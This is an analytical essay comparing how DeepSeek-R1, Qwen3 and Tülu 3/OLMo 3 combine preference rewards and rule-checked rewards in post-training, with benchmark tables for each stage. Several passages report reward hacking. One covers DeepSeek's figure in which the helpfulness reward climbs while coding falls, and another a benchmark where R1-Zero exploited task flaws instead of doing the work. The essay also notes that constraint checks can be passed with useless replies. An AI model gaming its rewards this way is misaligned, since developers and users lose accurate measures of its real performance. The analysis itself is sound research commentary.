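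The helpfulness model learned preferences from V3's comparisons of responses, all to non-reasoning questions. It has the same architecture as R1 plus an added scoring layer. Under the judging prompt, V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then had to weigh how helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative each response was, and look for missing information. Finally, it gave one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one response, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other.

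DeepSeek averaged four verdicts per pair and kept the pair only if the average difference was above 1. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, at least one of the four verdicts had to be "significantly better". The helpfulness model was therefore trained on 66,000 fairly clear-cut pairs. Its task in reinforcement learning was harder: distinguishing between 16 responses from one model at a low temperature. A preference model can do well on clear-cut pairs and still rank responses that similar almost at random.

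The helpfulness model was trained with one pass over the pairs in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. DeepSeek doesn't name the models that wrote the responses in the pairs, so readers can't tell how much R1's own responses differed from them by step 1,300, when the helpfulness model began scoring R1's responses.

The safety model works differently. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and trained the model to tell the two apart. It judges each response by itself and never compares two. In the notation of *DeepSeek-R1*,

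$$R_{\text{helpful}} = \mathrm{RM}_{\text{helpful}}(\text{Response}_A, \text{Response}_B), \qquad R_{\text{safety}} = \mathrm{RM}_{\text{safety}}(\text{Response})$$

The two responses in the helpfulness formula probably refer to how the reward model was trained. GRPO needs a single score for each response, which the model's added layer outputs.

The reward models also score different parts of a response. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the whole response, since the reasoning can also contain harmful content. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens and used the same settings for the safety model. It set no length limit when scoring with the helpfulness model. R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on one chat benchmark, well within the training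 length. Its full responses could run to 32,768 tokens in the first stage. If that cap stayed in place later, the safety model may have had to score texts several times longer than any in its training.

Hiding the reasoning from the helpfulness reward model only partly protects it from that model's influence. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so when a summary scores well, training also makes the reasoning before it more likely, including any habits that didn't affect the score. A model could in principle learn to reason less carefully on general prompts, because careful reasoning often makes no visible difference to a friendly summary, and then carry this habit over to code.

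### The reward-hacking figure

DeepSeek says it stopped at 400 steps because more training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. Its evidence is a single figure, which appears in the supplement to the version Nature published in 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Between steps 0 and 700, the helpfulness reward rises (on an axis from 3.00 to 5.00), while the share of problems the model solves in one attempt on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls (on an axis from 0.28 to 0.36).

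DeepSeek doesn't specify in the caption or accompanying text which model it trained in this run, which checkpoint it started from or which prompts it used. It also doesn't say whether the run used rule-checked rewards, as R1's last 400 steps did, or whether the curves come from more than one run. Nor does it explain how it chose 400 steps.

The label is also questionable because reward hacking means that the score rises without an improvement in what it should measure. Here that is helpfulness to users, but the figure tracks programming. DeepSeek's explanation is that the model learned to produce responses that score well but diverge from what people want, and that this can show up as worse performance on complex reasoning. That may well be right, but a model trained on chat for hundreds of steps might also get worse at programming through forgetting, even with a perfect preference model,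 and this would produce the same two curves. To show reward hacking, DeepSeek would have needed people, or at least an independent judge, to rate the responses as the reward climbed.

To counter forgetting, a developer should add more reasoning prompts to the training mixture, although R1's last 400 steps did include some. Reward hacking should instead be addressed by improving the preference model or stopping training earlier.

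The 400 steps may also not have been short enough. When Baldo and colleagues trained a reasoning model with a preference model as the only reward, counselling and creative-writing scores had fallen below their peaks by the end of a run of 102,400 responses. By the estimate above, a similar number of R1's responses, 93,000, received a preference or safety score. Baldo and colleagues used a different preference model and different prompts, so R1 may not have declined in the same way, but DeepSeek reports no measure of chat quality during the stage that would rule out a decline.

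DeepSeek presents its brief use of preference rewards as a workaround. Where it had no reliable reward, it relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It hopes that more robust reward models will make this unnecessary. By contrast, it regards rules and language models that compare a response with a known answer as resistant to reward hacking.

Rule-checked rewards also have limited resistance to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave R1-Zero and V3 the same tasks with tools and counted how often each exploited a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%, with a large gap in all four families of tasks. The two models differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that rule-checked training caused the gap. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a long run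 of rule-checked training is harmless and that only the preference reward is dangerous.

### What the second stage changed

DeepSeek saved the model after each stage and called the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The results below include ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, many about code or mathematics, on which a language model compares responses.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (SFT on 800K) | R1 (second RL stage) |
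|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

From Dev3 to R1, scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. The AIME score rose by 1.7 points, or about half a problem on a test of 30. The large gain in chat and almost unchanged result in mathematics appear to match what supporters of a short final preference stage would predict.

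DeepSeek trained R1 for 1,700 steps after Dev3 and used preference rewards only in the last 400. It reports no results for the model at step 1,300, so the change from Dev3 to R1 reflects both the preference reward and a much longer run on rule-checked rewards.

The first reasoning RL stage changed chat scores only modestly, raising AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowering ArenaHard by 3.8. If another 1,300 steps of similar training had similar effects, most of the jump in chat scores came from the last 400 steps. In those steps, only the preference reward could score a good essay above a bad one when both were in the right format and language. It probably caused most of the jump, although the exact size of its contribution is unknown.

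The missing checkpoint is a bigger problem for reasoning, because a loss could go unnoticed. If AIME had reached 83% by step 1,300 and the preference reward had then lowered it by three points, the table would look the same. The Codeforces results give some reason to suspect such a loss. R1's rating rose by 283 points over the second stage, more than in any earlier stage, yet in DeepSeek's own reward-hacking figure, Codeforces performance falls as the helpfulness reward rises. Both results would make sense if the rating rose by more than 283 points during the 1,300 rule-checked steps and then fell during the last 400, or if the reasoning prompts in the mixture prevented any loss. An evaluation at step 1,300 would have distinguished between these explanations.

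R1-Zero still beats R1 on some reasoning tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%. Blaming the preference reward for this would be a mistake, because the AIME score fell by almost 19 points between R1-Zero and Dev1, before any preference reward was introduced. DeepSeek attributes that drop to the small size of the cold-start data.

DeepSeek identifies one drawback of the general rewards. On a Chinese test of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, because it refused to answer some of them. In the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek attributes the refusals to safety training and says R1 could have scored over 70% without it. The safety reward therefore seems to have lowered the score by at least six points, an effect that none of the chat benchmarks would have revealed.

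The chat gains also need some discounting. V3 labelled the preference pairs with ArenaHard's judging prompt, using the same criteria in the same order and the same five verdicts. The helpfulness model thus learned to predict the verdicts of a judge following ArenaHard's instructions, and R1 was then trained to score well on it. The benchmark's judge also saw only the final summary, the same part that the helpfulness model scored. Some of the rise from 75.6 to 92.3 may reflect a good fit to this way of judging, so it may be a poor guide to how much more people would like the responses.

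This can't account for all of R1's gains. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged ArenaHard, while V3 had labelled the training pairs, so R1 wasn't simply trained on the preferences of the model that judged it. R1 gained even more on AlpacaEval, where a different and much shorter prompt tells the judge only to pick the best output from a human perspective. AlpacaEval scores are also adjusted for length, and R1's summaries weren't especially long.

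The best evidence that doesn't rely on language models as judges comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses to their own prompts. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google Gemini model in the ranking that adjusts for style. Users therefore liked the finished model even after an adjustment for length and formatting, which preference models tend to overvalue. However, DeepSeek reports no Arena votes for Dev3, so we don't know how much improvement users would have noticed from the second stage.

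## What did Qwen3's final stage add, and what did it cost?

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025. Its training ended with a general RL stage that combined rule-checked rewards, a generative judge and a preference model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, this stage improved chat, instruction following and tool use, but lowered scores by 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores from before and after the stage, which DeepSeek didn't do for R1's last 400 steps. The scores also suggest that the SFT stage just before general RL hurt math performance more than general RL did.

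### From cold start to mode fusion

*What Broke & Why* presents R1 and Qwen3 as following the same sequence: SFT on reasoning examples, reasoning RL, more SFT and more RL. Both recipes fit that description, but Qwen made different choices within each stage, and some of them affect how its results compare with DeepSeek's.

For the cold start, Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to filter out problems that were hard to verify or that the older model could solve without writing out its reasoning. Qwen's previous reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen rejected solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, signs of guessing, a summary that didn't match the reasoning, or abrupt changes of language or style. Qwen used few examples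 and training steps because it wanted the model to learn how to reason at length without limiting what reinforcement learning could add later.

QwQ-32B was trained with reasoning RL and then, for a short stage, with what Qwen called a "general reward model" and some rule-based checks. So a preference reward had shaped the model that wrote Qwen3's first examples well before Qwen3 itself was trained with one.

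The reasoning RL stage used only 3,995 "query-verifier pairs", each a problem with a way of checking the answer. That is about a twentieth of the 80,000 reasoning prompts in DeepSeek's data table. Qwen chose them by four criteria:

- the problem did not appear in the cold start
- the cold-start model could learn from it
- it was as hard as possible
- together, the problems covered a broad range of subfields

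The second criterion limits the third. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so the most useful hard problems are ones it solves occasionally.

Qwen trained with GRPO, using large batches and many responses per problem. It reused responses from slightly older versions of the model to get more training out of each one, and kept the model's entropy stable or slowly rising so that the responses stayed varied. Over 170 steps, the AIME 2024 score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

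Qwen3 trained for 170 steps and R1-Zero for 10,400, but that doesn't mean Qwen3 needed only a sixtieth of the training. It had already learned from QwQ-32B's solutions and started at 70.1, while R1-Zero started from a base model at 15.6. Qwen3's steps may also have been much larger. Qwen calls its batches large but doesn't give their size. With 32 problems per step, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, 170 steps would cover Qwen's problem set about 1.4 times, and with 512 they would cover it almost 22 times.

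The third stage, "thinking mode fusion", taught the model to answer with or without long reasoning, depending on a marker in the user's message. It used SFT on a mix of thinking and non-thinking examples. After reasoning RL, Qwen had the model solve the cold-start problems again, and selected the thinking examples from its solutions. Using the model's own output was meant to protect what it had learned. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks, and Qwen assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists.

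DeepSeek restarted from the base model for its second round of SFT. Qwen instead continued training the weights from reasoning RL, so SFT could overwrite what the model had learned in that stage.

### Three kinds of reward in one stage

The final stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some required the model to follow instructions about content, length or structure, or to switch its reasoning on and off correctly. In others, it used tools over several turns and received real feedback from the environment. The stage also included open-ended requests, intended to make the model's responses more helpful and engaging, and specialized tasks such as answering from retrieved documents without making things up.

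Qwen used three kinds of reward for these tasks. Rules scored properties that a program can check, such as whether a response followed the required format. Where a question had a reference answer but rules might be too strict in matching responses to it, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the response against the reference. For the third reward, a preference model scored responses without a reference answer. Qwen trained this model on human preference data, whereas DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness model on another language model's judgements.

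Qwen credits well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking and makes no such claim for the preference model. It doesn't disclose how many steps the stage lasted or what share of prompts each reward scored. Because the stage used both rules and a preference model, its results don't show what the preference model would have done alone.

### Separating the two losses

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. The scores below are for thinking mode. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and languages. CounterFactQA and ToolUse are Qwen's own tests, and CounterFactQA checks whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise.

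| | After reasoning RL | After fusion SFT | After general RL | Change from SFT | Change from general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | +3.2 | +8.4 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +10.9 | +6.8 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +7.1 | +15.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
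| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

AIME fell by 2.4 points in total, 1.9 of them during SFT. LiveCodeBench fell by 2.7 points, 1.2 during SFT and 1.5 during general RL. More than half of the combined loss therefore came before the final stage, general RL. Comparing only the model after reasoning RL with the finished one would not separate the losses from these two stages.

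The AIME loss from general RL may not be real. Qwen averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 questions, or 1,920 attempts, so half a point is about ten attempts. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, since the standard error of the difference between two such scores is up to about 1.25 points. The 1.9-point loss from SFT is more likely to be real, but it is still only about 1.5 times that upper limit. These calculations also leave out variation between training runs, and Qwen reports only one run.

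The largest model's AIME score is another reason for doubt. It was 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7 in the final evaluation, so it apparently did not fall over the last two stages. But Qwen may have measured the two scores with different settings, such as different limits on output length, which could hide a small drop.

General RL also affected the two modes differently. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B's AIME score rose from 28.5 to 31.0 during the stage, its GPQA Diamond score rose from 50.4 to 54.6, and its LiveCodeBench score barely changed, from 31.1 to 31.3. If the stage had made the model forget mathematics or programming in general, we would expect these scores to fall too. Any loss seems to have affected the use of long reasoning more than the underlying knowledge.

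The biggest gains came on tasks where rules can supply much of the reward. ToolUse rose by 15.1 points, and a test of switching between modes rose from 88.7 to 98.9. ArenaHard, which comes closest to measuring what a preference model rewards, rose by only 4.4 points, compared with 16.7 for R1. However, Qwen3-32B started the stage at 89.4 and had little room to improve. The judge with a reference answer could also have contributed to the ArenaHard gain, because many of the test's prompts involve code or mathematics.

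ArenaHard would be a poor way to detect damage to reasoning. The finished Qwen3-32B scored 93.8 on it with reasoning and 92.8 without, while its AIME scores were 81.4 and 31.0, respectively. A developer who tracked only chat scores during the final stage would probably miss a large loss in the model's ability to solve hard problems.

### Why reasoning scores fell

Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to handle complex problems. They accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. Their decision is understandable given the sizes of the gains and losses, at least for a general-purpose assistant. Someone who wanted a model only for competition programming might have preferred the version from two stages earlier.

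The Qwen3 team didn't test the conjecture. It covers two stages that changed the model in quite different ways. A more specific explanation for the SFT stage is that learning to answer without reasoning interferes with learning to reason.

In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) tested this kind of interference on Qwen3 models. They fine-tuned the models on 1,500 olympiad-level problems with long reasoning and 375 to 6,000 school-level problems with short solutions. The more short solutions they included, the less accurate the models became in thinking mode. All the examples were mathematics, so a broader range of subjects couldn't have caused the loss.

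The order of the examples also mattered. Averaged over all the proportions, alternating between the two kinds worked best, with 20.8% accuracy on the hard problems and 69.5% on the easy ones. Putting the long-reasoning examples last did equally well on the hard problems. However, the best order changed with the proportions.

The experiment shows that interference can happen, but it is a poor guide to how much happened in Qwen3. An accuracy of about 20% is far below Qwen3-32B's level on hard mathematics, even allowing for the different problems. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the long examples, whereas Qwen used its own model's solutions to avoid this sort of damage.

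Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's core contributors, later gave a similar explanation in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026). Lin writes that the team "did not get everything right" when it merged the two modes. Users want short, direct, predictable answers from a model that doesn't reason, but they want a reasoning model to explore alternatives and spend more tokens on hard problems. Lin thinks carelessly merged data makes the reasoning bloated and indecisive and the quick answers less reliable. Lin is writing from experience and gives no measurements, but this explanation fits the AIME result better than the breadth of tasks alone does.

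None of this explains the 1.5-point drop on LiveCodeBench during general RL. The conjecture about broad training could be right in this case, or the preference model could have rewarded habits that hurt programming, as DeepSeek suspected in its own experiment. Qwen could have distinguished between these explanations by repeating the stage without the preference model, keeping everything else unchanged.

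Qwen's earlier model, QwQ-32B, suggests that such losses stay small when the stage is short. Qwen reported that a small number of general RL steps improved the model's instruction following, alignment with human preference and tool use "without significant performance drop in math and coding". Qwen gave no exact figures, so there may have been no loss, or one as small as Qwen3-32B's.

### The smaller models skipped these stages

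Only the 235-billion and 32-billion-parameter models went through all four stages. Qwen trained the other six, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The student first learned to imitate the teachers' responses in both modes. It then generated its own responses and learned to match the token probabilities that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B assigned to them, a method called on-policy distillation.

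Qwen compared this second step, on-policy distillation, with reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics and code. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning left that share unchanged.

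Distillation can pass on the effects of preference training without giving the student any preference reward. In thinking mode, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.3 on AIME 2024, about the same as QwQ-32B, and 91.7 on ArenaHard, slightly higher than QwQ-32B. Its teachers already combined both kinds of training, so Qwen didn't have to choose an order of rewards for the student. The student's results are therefore not independent evidence for the order Qwen used with the teachers.

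### What changed in later Qwen recipes

Qwen's first change was to drop the merged model and, in July 2025, release separate models for reasoning and direct answers. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, described this as a reversal of the April design. Lin explains that many commercial customers wanted cheap, fast answers for routine work, and that separate models let the team solve each one's data problems more cleanly. A dedicated reasoning model does not require fusion SFT, which was probably the main source of Qwen3-32B's drop in AIME score. Qwen could therefore avoid much of that drop without moving or shortening general RL.

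*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that take images and video as well as text, keeps reasoning RL before general RL. The reasoning stage used about 30,000 problems, more than seven times as many as Qwen3 used. Qwen discarded image problems that an early version of its largest model failed on all 16 attempts, and for each model it also removed problems with a pass rate above 90%. Distillation now comes before reinforcement learning instead of replacing it.

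In the final stage, the rewards changed more than the order did. Qwen still wanted helpful, accurate and well-written answers to open-ended questions, but it lists only two sources of reward: rules, and a generative judge that compares responses with a reference answer. There is no preference model that scores responses without a reference. Qwen did use reward models earlier, to filter the SFT examples for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. Learned judgements of quality were therefore used at the start of training, where the model can't exploit them by trial and error.

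Qwen also used the final stage to correct specific faults. Habits such as mixing languages or repeating text are rare in ordinary responses, so penalties for them would seldom apply. Qwen therefore collected prompts that tend to provoke these habits and trained the model on those prompts with frequent penalties. It also added tasks with checkable answers, such as reading unusual clock faces, to correct wrong assumptions the model had picked up during SFT.

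By April 2026, Qwen had moved further from the original four stages. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also handles speech. For the part that writes text, Qwen first trained specialist teachers, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model on their outputs. It then used distillation to make answers to spoken questions as good as answers to typed ones. A last round of reinforcement learning dealt with problems in long conversations, including unwanted changes of language, an inconsistent persona and forgotten instructions.

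This recipe still ends with reinforcement learning to make the model pleasant and reliable to talk to, although the reward targets particular faults more than general appeal. The Qwen team believes that the last two stages improved instruction following. The finished model matched its text-only counterpart on IF-Eval, at 89.7, and did slightly better on a harder test of the same kind, but it scored 1.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.8 lower on a set of olympiad problems. The two models also differ in many other ways, including the amount of audio in their training, so the final stage may not have contributed to these gaps.

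Qwen used preference training earlier for the module that produces speech. It applied DPO to human-annotated pairs, together with rule-checked rewards, then fine-tuned the module to reproduce particular voices.

Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest flagship, scored near the top of coding benchmarks. No stage-by-stage results for it appear to be public, so the Qwen3-32B table is still the clearest measurement of a final general RL stage's effect on a Qwen model.

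## Why did Tülu 3 train on preferences before rule-checked rewards?

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Its recipe, described in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), reverses the order used for R1 and Qwen3. It starts with SFT, continues with preference training using DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards. The order is probably largely a result of Ai2 building on its previous recipe, Tülu 2, which consisted of SFT and DPO. Ai2 added the new stage at the end to sharpen skills that a program can check. Its experiments then suggested that a model trained with DPO after SFT was a better starting point for that stage than one trained with SFT alone.

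Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, two months before R1. Its models write short worked solutions rather than reasoning at length, and Ai2 capped responses at 2,048 tokens in the last training stage, compared with 32,768 or more for R1-Zero. The results are therefore about ordinary chat models. Ai2 didn't apply the same order to a long-reasoning model until OLMo 3, a year later.

### Three stages on top of Llama 3.1

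Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 939,344 examples. Just over a third were mathematics, many of them synthetic problems, and the rest covered code, instruction following, safety, many languages and real conversations with chatbots. Ai2 trained the 8B and 70B models on the data twice in batches of 128, or about 14,700 updates each.

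For the preference stage, Ai2 built about 270,000 pairs of responses for the 8B model, 330,000 for the 70B and 360,000 for the 405B. The prompts came partly from the SFT data and partly from new sources, including more real conversations and requests with added constraints. For most prompts, Ai2 collected four responses from a pool of models, including Tülu 3's own SFT version. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from those with lower ratings. One pass over the pairs took about 2,100 updates for the 8B model and 2,600 for the 70B.

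The last stage used what Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that other developers soon adopted. The training set was small:

| Prompts | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 7,473 | Final number |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7,500 | Final answer |
| Requests with constraints | 14,973 | Whether the response obeys the constraint |

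A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned nothing. Training used PPO and ran for 100,000 episodes on the 8B model and 400,000 on the 70B, or about 3 and 13 passes over the prompts, where an episode is one response to one prompt. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million responses, more than ten times as many as the 70B run. The 8B model also saw more than five times as many responses in its preference pairs as it generated in reinforcement learning, so Tülu 3 differs from R1 in the proportions of its training as well as the order.

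### What each stage added

Lambert and colleagues tested the models after every stage. The averages below cover twelve benchmarks for the 8B and 70B models and ten for the 405B. Several of these benchmarks are not shown separately.

| Model | After | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 60.4 | 31.5 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| | DPO | 64.4 | 42.0 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 33.5 | 87.2 |
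| | RLVR | 64.8 | 43.7 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 34.5 | 85.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 72.6 | 53.7 | 91.1 | 82.1 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| | DPO | 75.9 | 62.3 | 93.5 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| | RLVR | 76.0 | 63.0 | 93.5 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 88.3 |
| 405B | SFT | 77.5 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 87.7 |
| | DPO | 79.6 | 59.9 | 94.2 | 85.0 | 49.8 | 85.5 |
| | RLVR | 80.7 | 67.3 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 86.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, including in mathematics. It raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points, compared with 1.7 from reinforcement learning. Many of the DPO prompts came from an SFT set rich in mathematics, and a judge that rates truthfulness will often score the correct solution higher. So the preference stage also partly trained reasoning, and its benefit to mathematics can't be credited to learning what people like.

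The 405B model's MATH score fell by 3.5 points during DPO and then rose by 7.4 in the last stage, in which Ai2 trained only on the MATH problems. If the recipe had ended with DPO, the finished model would have kept the loss. This is a reason to put rule-checked rewards last that the smaller models' results don't provide. But it comes from one run, and Ai2 didn't test whether the same reinforcement learning, started from the 405B SFT model, would also have reached 67.3 on MATH.

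The gains from reinforcement learning were also measured on tasks similar to the training data. Ai2 trained on the GSM8K and MATH training sets and tested on their test sets, and the training constraints were of the kinds found in IF-Eval. For the 70B model, most of the gains are so small that they could be due to chance.

Scores on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, rose by 1.0, 0.2 and 1.6 points at the three model sizes during the last stage, even though no reward in that stage favoured pleasant responses. If training on checkable answers quickly erased earlier preference training, these scores should have fallen. But the stage was short, half of the prompts for the smaller models were requests with constraints rather than mathematics, and a KL penalty kept the models close to the DPO checkpoint. The table is therefore weak evidence about how thousands of training steps on long reasoning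 would affect the same preferences.

Safety scores, however, fell by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points during DPO. The four criteria GPT-4o used to rate responses didn't include harmlessness, so the preference pairs may have favoured responses that complied with a request over ones that refused it.

### Fixed pairs instead of a preference model

Ai2 generated the preference pairs before the DPO stage and didn't refresh them as the model changed. Some responses came from the SFT model that DPO started from, and including them improved the results. But no preference model scored the model's new outputs during DPO. Tülu 3 therefore tests early preference training but provides little evidence about early reinforcement learning against a preference model, which NVIDIA's preference-first recipe uses.

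Training on fixed preference pairs can still teach the model an overly simple rule, such as that longer answers are better, but it doesn't reward the model for finding answers that a preference model scores too highly.

Ai2 took one precaution against the length problem by using a length-normalized version of DPO, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

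where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the better and worse responses in tokens. Suppose every token of a response becomes 0.1% more likely. The log-ratio is then about 1.0 for a response of 1,000 tokens but only 0.1 for one of 100 tokens, so ordinary DPO gives the longer response ten times as much credit for the same change per token. Dividing by length gives both 0.001. This version beat ordinary DPO in Ai2's tests.

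Lambert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning (PPO) against a preference model in place of DPO. With little tuning, PPO reached a similar average score, but it took about 28 hours on two machines while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They chose DPO because PPO used 14 times as much machine time. They compared only the preference stage, so the results don't show which method would have better prepared the model for the next stage.

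### Experiments on the last stage

Ai2 tested the last stage mainly on the 8B model. In one test directly relevant to the order of training, Lambert and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the SFT model and to the DPO model. Both eventually earned about the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point to do so, and the DPO model usually did better on the test problems.

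That fits only loosely with the idea that preference training gives reasoning RL a better start. The divergence is measured from each run's own starting checkpoint, so the figure for the DPO model leaves out the change DPO had already made. The DPO model had also had more training, some of it on mathematics. To show that the preferences themselves helped, Ai2 would have needed a third run, starting from an SFT model given an equal amount of extra training on good solutions. Ai2 also compared only starts with and without DPO. It reports no run with DPO after reinforcement learning, which it would need to show that DPO works better first.

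Ai2 also tried four values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1. A correct response earns 10 points, so at β = 0.05, turning a reliably wrong answer into a reliably right one offsets the penalty for a divergence of up to 200 (0.05 × 200 = 10). At β = 0.01, it offsets the penalty for a divergence of up to 1,000.

Weaker KL penalties let the model drift further and collect more reward on the training problems, but its average across the benchmark suite tended to suffer. Lambert and colleagues call this overoptimization, a term that covers two problems here. On mathematics, a correct final answer is hard to fake, so a falling average more likely means that the model was losing other skills. Constraints are easier to exploit. A program can confirm that a response contains no commas without checking whether it answers the question, so a model can in principle earn full reward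 with a useless reply. Preference models can be exploited too, and this is their main weakness, so a KL penalty is a reasonable precaution with rule-checked rewards of this sort.

*Tülu 3* gives two values for the 70B model's penalty, β = 0.07 in the table of settings and 0.7 in the text. The difference matters because the reward for a correct answer would offset a divergence of about 143 with the smaller value and 14 with the larger. The smaller value is more plausible, as it falls within the range that Ai2 tried on the 8B model. If the larger one is right, the penalty might explain why the 70B model changed so little.

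Ai2 also tried adding a preference model's scores to the rule-checked reward in the last stage. This made the results noisier, and the rule-checked reward worked better alone. The scores may have been redundant, since the model had just learned from the same kind of judgements through DPO. The two rewards may also have disagreed about the same response, a problem R1 avoided by giving most prompts only one of them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't cover open-ended prompts, where no rule-checked reward exists and a preference model would have added useful information.

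The preference model was still useful in the last stage of Tülu 3. The best results came from using its weights to initialize the network that predicts rewards in PPO. The model had already been trained to tell good responses from bad ones, but it supplied no rewards in this stage.

### OLMo 3 applies the order to long reasoning

Ai2 kept the sequence for its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, January 2025) adopted the Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2, again with RLVR as the final stage. OLMo 3, from November 2025, is the more informative successor. It includes Think, a version that reasons at length before it answers.

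OLMo 3 Think still goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at each stage and notes that most open reasoning models use only some of the three. It also repeats the comparison of starting points and finds that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT, so DPO did more than give the model a head start. This is the best evidence from Ai2 that a DPO stage prepares a reasoning model for reinforcement learning, and it removes the objection that the Tülu 3 result might apply only to short answers.

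OLMo 3 Think is weaker evidence about preferences because of how Ai2 made its preference pairs. Ai2 used Delta Learning, which relies on a gap in quality between two models. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response in each pair, and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. No person or judge model compared the two responses. The larger model's response counts as better because that model is generally better at mathematics, code and chat. OLMo 3 Think therefore learns mostly how a strong reasoner differs from a weak one.

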